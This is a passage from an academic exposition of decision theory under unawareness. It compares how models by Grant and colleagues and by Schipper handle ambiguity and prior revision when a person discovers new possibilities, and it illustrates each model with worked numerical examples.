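The set shrinks because the policymaker gives small households an exact probability, which she cannot get just by thinking of household size. If she thought of household size but did not know how common small households were in her country, she could let their probability be anything from 0 to 1. The campaign's chance of success would again range from 9/26 to 7/11, and she would still impose the quarantine, so this revision satisfies the supremum rule. Grant and colleagues note that she could infer the figure of 11/24 from representative data once someone had measured household size. A defender of choice invariance could therefore argue that her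 choice changes because she has learned something about her country, and that the example does not show how awareness alone should affect her choice.

In *Ambiguity and awareness*, an earlier draft, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) point out that ambiguity can increase with awareness in Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's model. Ambiguity changes in opposite directions in the two models because they start from different kinds of ignorance. The trader had precise beliefs about the weather she knew, and the discovery added states about which she had little evidence. The policymaker already had imprecise beliefs about the campaign, and the discovery explained why the evidence conflicted. The coherent model covers only refinements, so it does not apply to someone who wrongly thought her list of possibilities was complete.

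It also assumes a close match between the policymaker's beliefs and facts she cannot describe. Her range has to equal the range she would get by conditioning on household size, though she has never thought of it. Trials in enough different countries could produce this match, but a person with no such data could not find the right range. Grant and colleagues say the assumption is testable in principle, because an observer could record her beliefs once she is fully aware and work out what her earlier sets should have been.

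### Ambiguity that fades with evidence

A discovery can bring ambiguity that later evidence removes. In the model of Grant, Meneghel and Tourky (2022), in *Learning under unawareness*, a person repeatedly observes the results of the acts she knows about, and occasionally discovers new acts and consequences. After t observations, her set contains every measure of the form

a/(a + t) × π + t/(a + t) × (frequencies in h).

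Here π can be any measure on the states she can conceive of, and h can be any history consistent with what she has observed. The fixed number a determines how slowly she comes to rely on the data. The ambiguity of an event is the difference between its highest and lowest probabilities in the set.

Suppose a is 2 and the trader has recorded her ice cream sales for 18 days, making a profit on 12 of them. Her probability of a profit on ice cream lies between 12/20 = 0.6 and 14/20 = 0.7. She then discovers raincoats, which another stall sells, and observes both for ten days. Ice cream makes a profit on seven of those days and raincoats on six.

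| After 28 days | Lowest probability of a profit | Highest | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 19/30 ≈ 0.63 | 21/30 = 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Raincoats | 6/30 = 0.20 | 26/30 ≈ 0.87 | 0.67 |

Raincoats are more ambiguous because she doesn't know how they would have done on the first 18 days, so she allows for anything from 0 to 18 further profits. After 298 days, the ambiguity is 2/300 for ice cream and 20/300 for raincoats. Grant, Meneghel and Tourky proved that the ambiguity of any event, once she can describe it, almost surely approaches zero. They assume that, given the past, every future observation has the same distribution.

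By contrast, a newly observed consequence of an old act is no more ambiguous than a familiar one. If hail wrecks her ice cream stall for the first time, she knows it never did so before, so the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is the same as for a profit on ice cream. The model treats such a discovery as a refinement because, as in Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness*, her state space always includes an unknown consequence.

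In each period, the agent first extends every measure in her old set to the new states in every possible way, then moves all the extensions towards the latest observation. The first step satisfies the supremum rule for equal weights and leaves the value of every old act unchanged, so her choices among old acts can change only because of what she has observed.

### Doubt about the prior

In Schipper's model, the person acts on one measure at a time but is not certain it is the right one. She has several priors and a second-order belief, which gives each prior a probability. She proceeds in four steps:

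1. She assigns second-order probabilities to her priors.
2. She acts on the prior with the highest second-order probability.
3. After a discovery, she considers extensions of her old priors. The second-order probabilities of each prior's extensions add up to the probability that the prior had.
4. She acts on the extension with the highest second-order probability.

Schipper adapted this procedure from a 2012 theory by Pietro Ortoleva, in which a person abandons her prior when something happens that she had considered very unlikely. In Schipper's version, just becoming aware of a possibility can lead her to abandon her prior, even if the possibility has not happened.

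Suppose the commuter has two priors about tomorrow's weather. The probability of rain is 1/2 under the first and 2/3 under the second. She assigns a second-order probability of 3/4 to the first prior and 1/4 to the second, so she acts on the first. Then she realises that the day could be windy or calm. She considers four extensions of the first prior and one of the second.

| Prior extended | Windy rain | Calm rain | Windy and dry | Calm and dry | Second-order probability |
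|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| First | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| First | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/16 |
| First | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The last row has the highest second-order probability, so she now acts on a measure that gives rain a probability of 2/3. (Schipper's note prints a different measure here, with a marginal of 3/4. The table uses one from an earlier figure in the note, which correctly extends the second prior.) To an observer, she has gone from thinking rain and dry weather equally likely to thinking rain twice as likely, apparently breaking reverse Bayesianism. Her choices change too. Before the discovery, she would have chosen a ticket that pays 12 if it stays dry over one that pays 10 if it rains, because their expected payoffs were 6 and 5. Now she chooses the rain ticket, because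 its expected payoff is about 6.7 and the dry ticket's is 4.

Her initial doubt can be as small as we like. If she gives the second prior a probability of only 1/100, she can divide the first prior's 99/100 equally among 100 extensions. Each extension then gets 0.0099, less than the second prior's 0.01.

The reversal comes from step 4, in which she compares individual extensions and so ignores that four of them agree about rain. Step 3 does not cause it, since every extension has the right marginal and the four extensions of the first prior still have a combined second-order probability of 3/4.

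Her second-order belief follows the summing rule, which preserves the choices of someone who averages. But she acts on the measure with the highest value, so the supremum rule would preserve her choices. Under that rule, at least one extension of the first prior would have at least three times the value of every extension of the second. In Schipper's example, the first prior starts at 3/4 but its highest-valued extension has only 3/16, while the highest value for the second prior stays at 1/4.

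Schipper uses the example both to criticise reverse Bayesianism and to generalise it. He argues that it is unclear why a person should keep her old ratios when the state space on which she based them turns out to be incomplete. The generalisation may suit what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which can change a person's whole outlook. If the person has no doubt about her prior, the procedure reduces to ordinary reverse Bayesianism.

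But the example gives the commuter little reason to change her mind about rain. If she had considered only two extensions of the first prior, each would have had a second-order probability of 3/8, and she would have kept the dry ticket. Whether she switches depends on how finely she divides the possibilities for wind, which has nothing to do with how well either prior predicts rain or how much the discovery has shaken her confidence.
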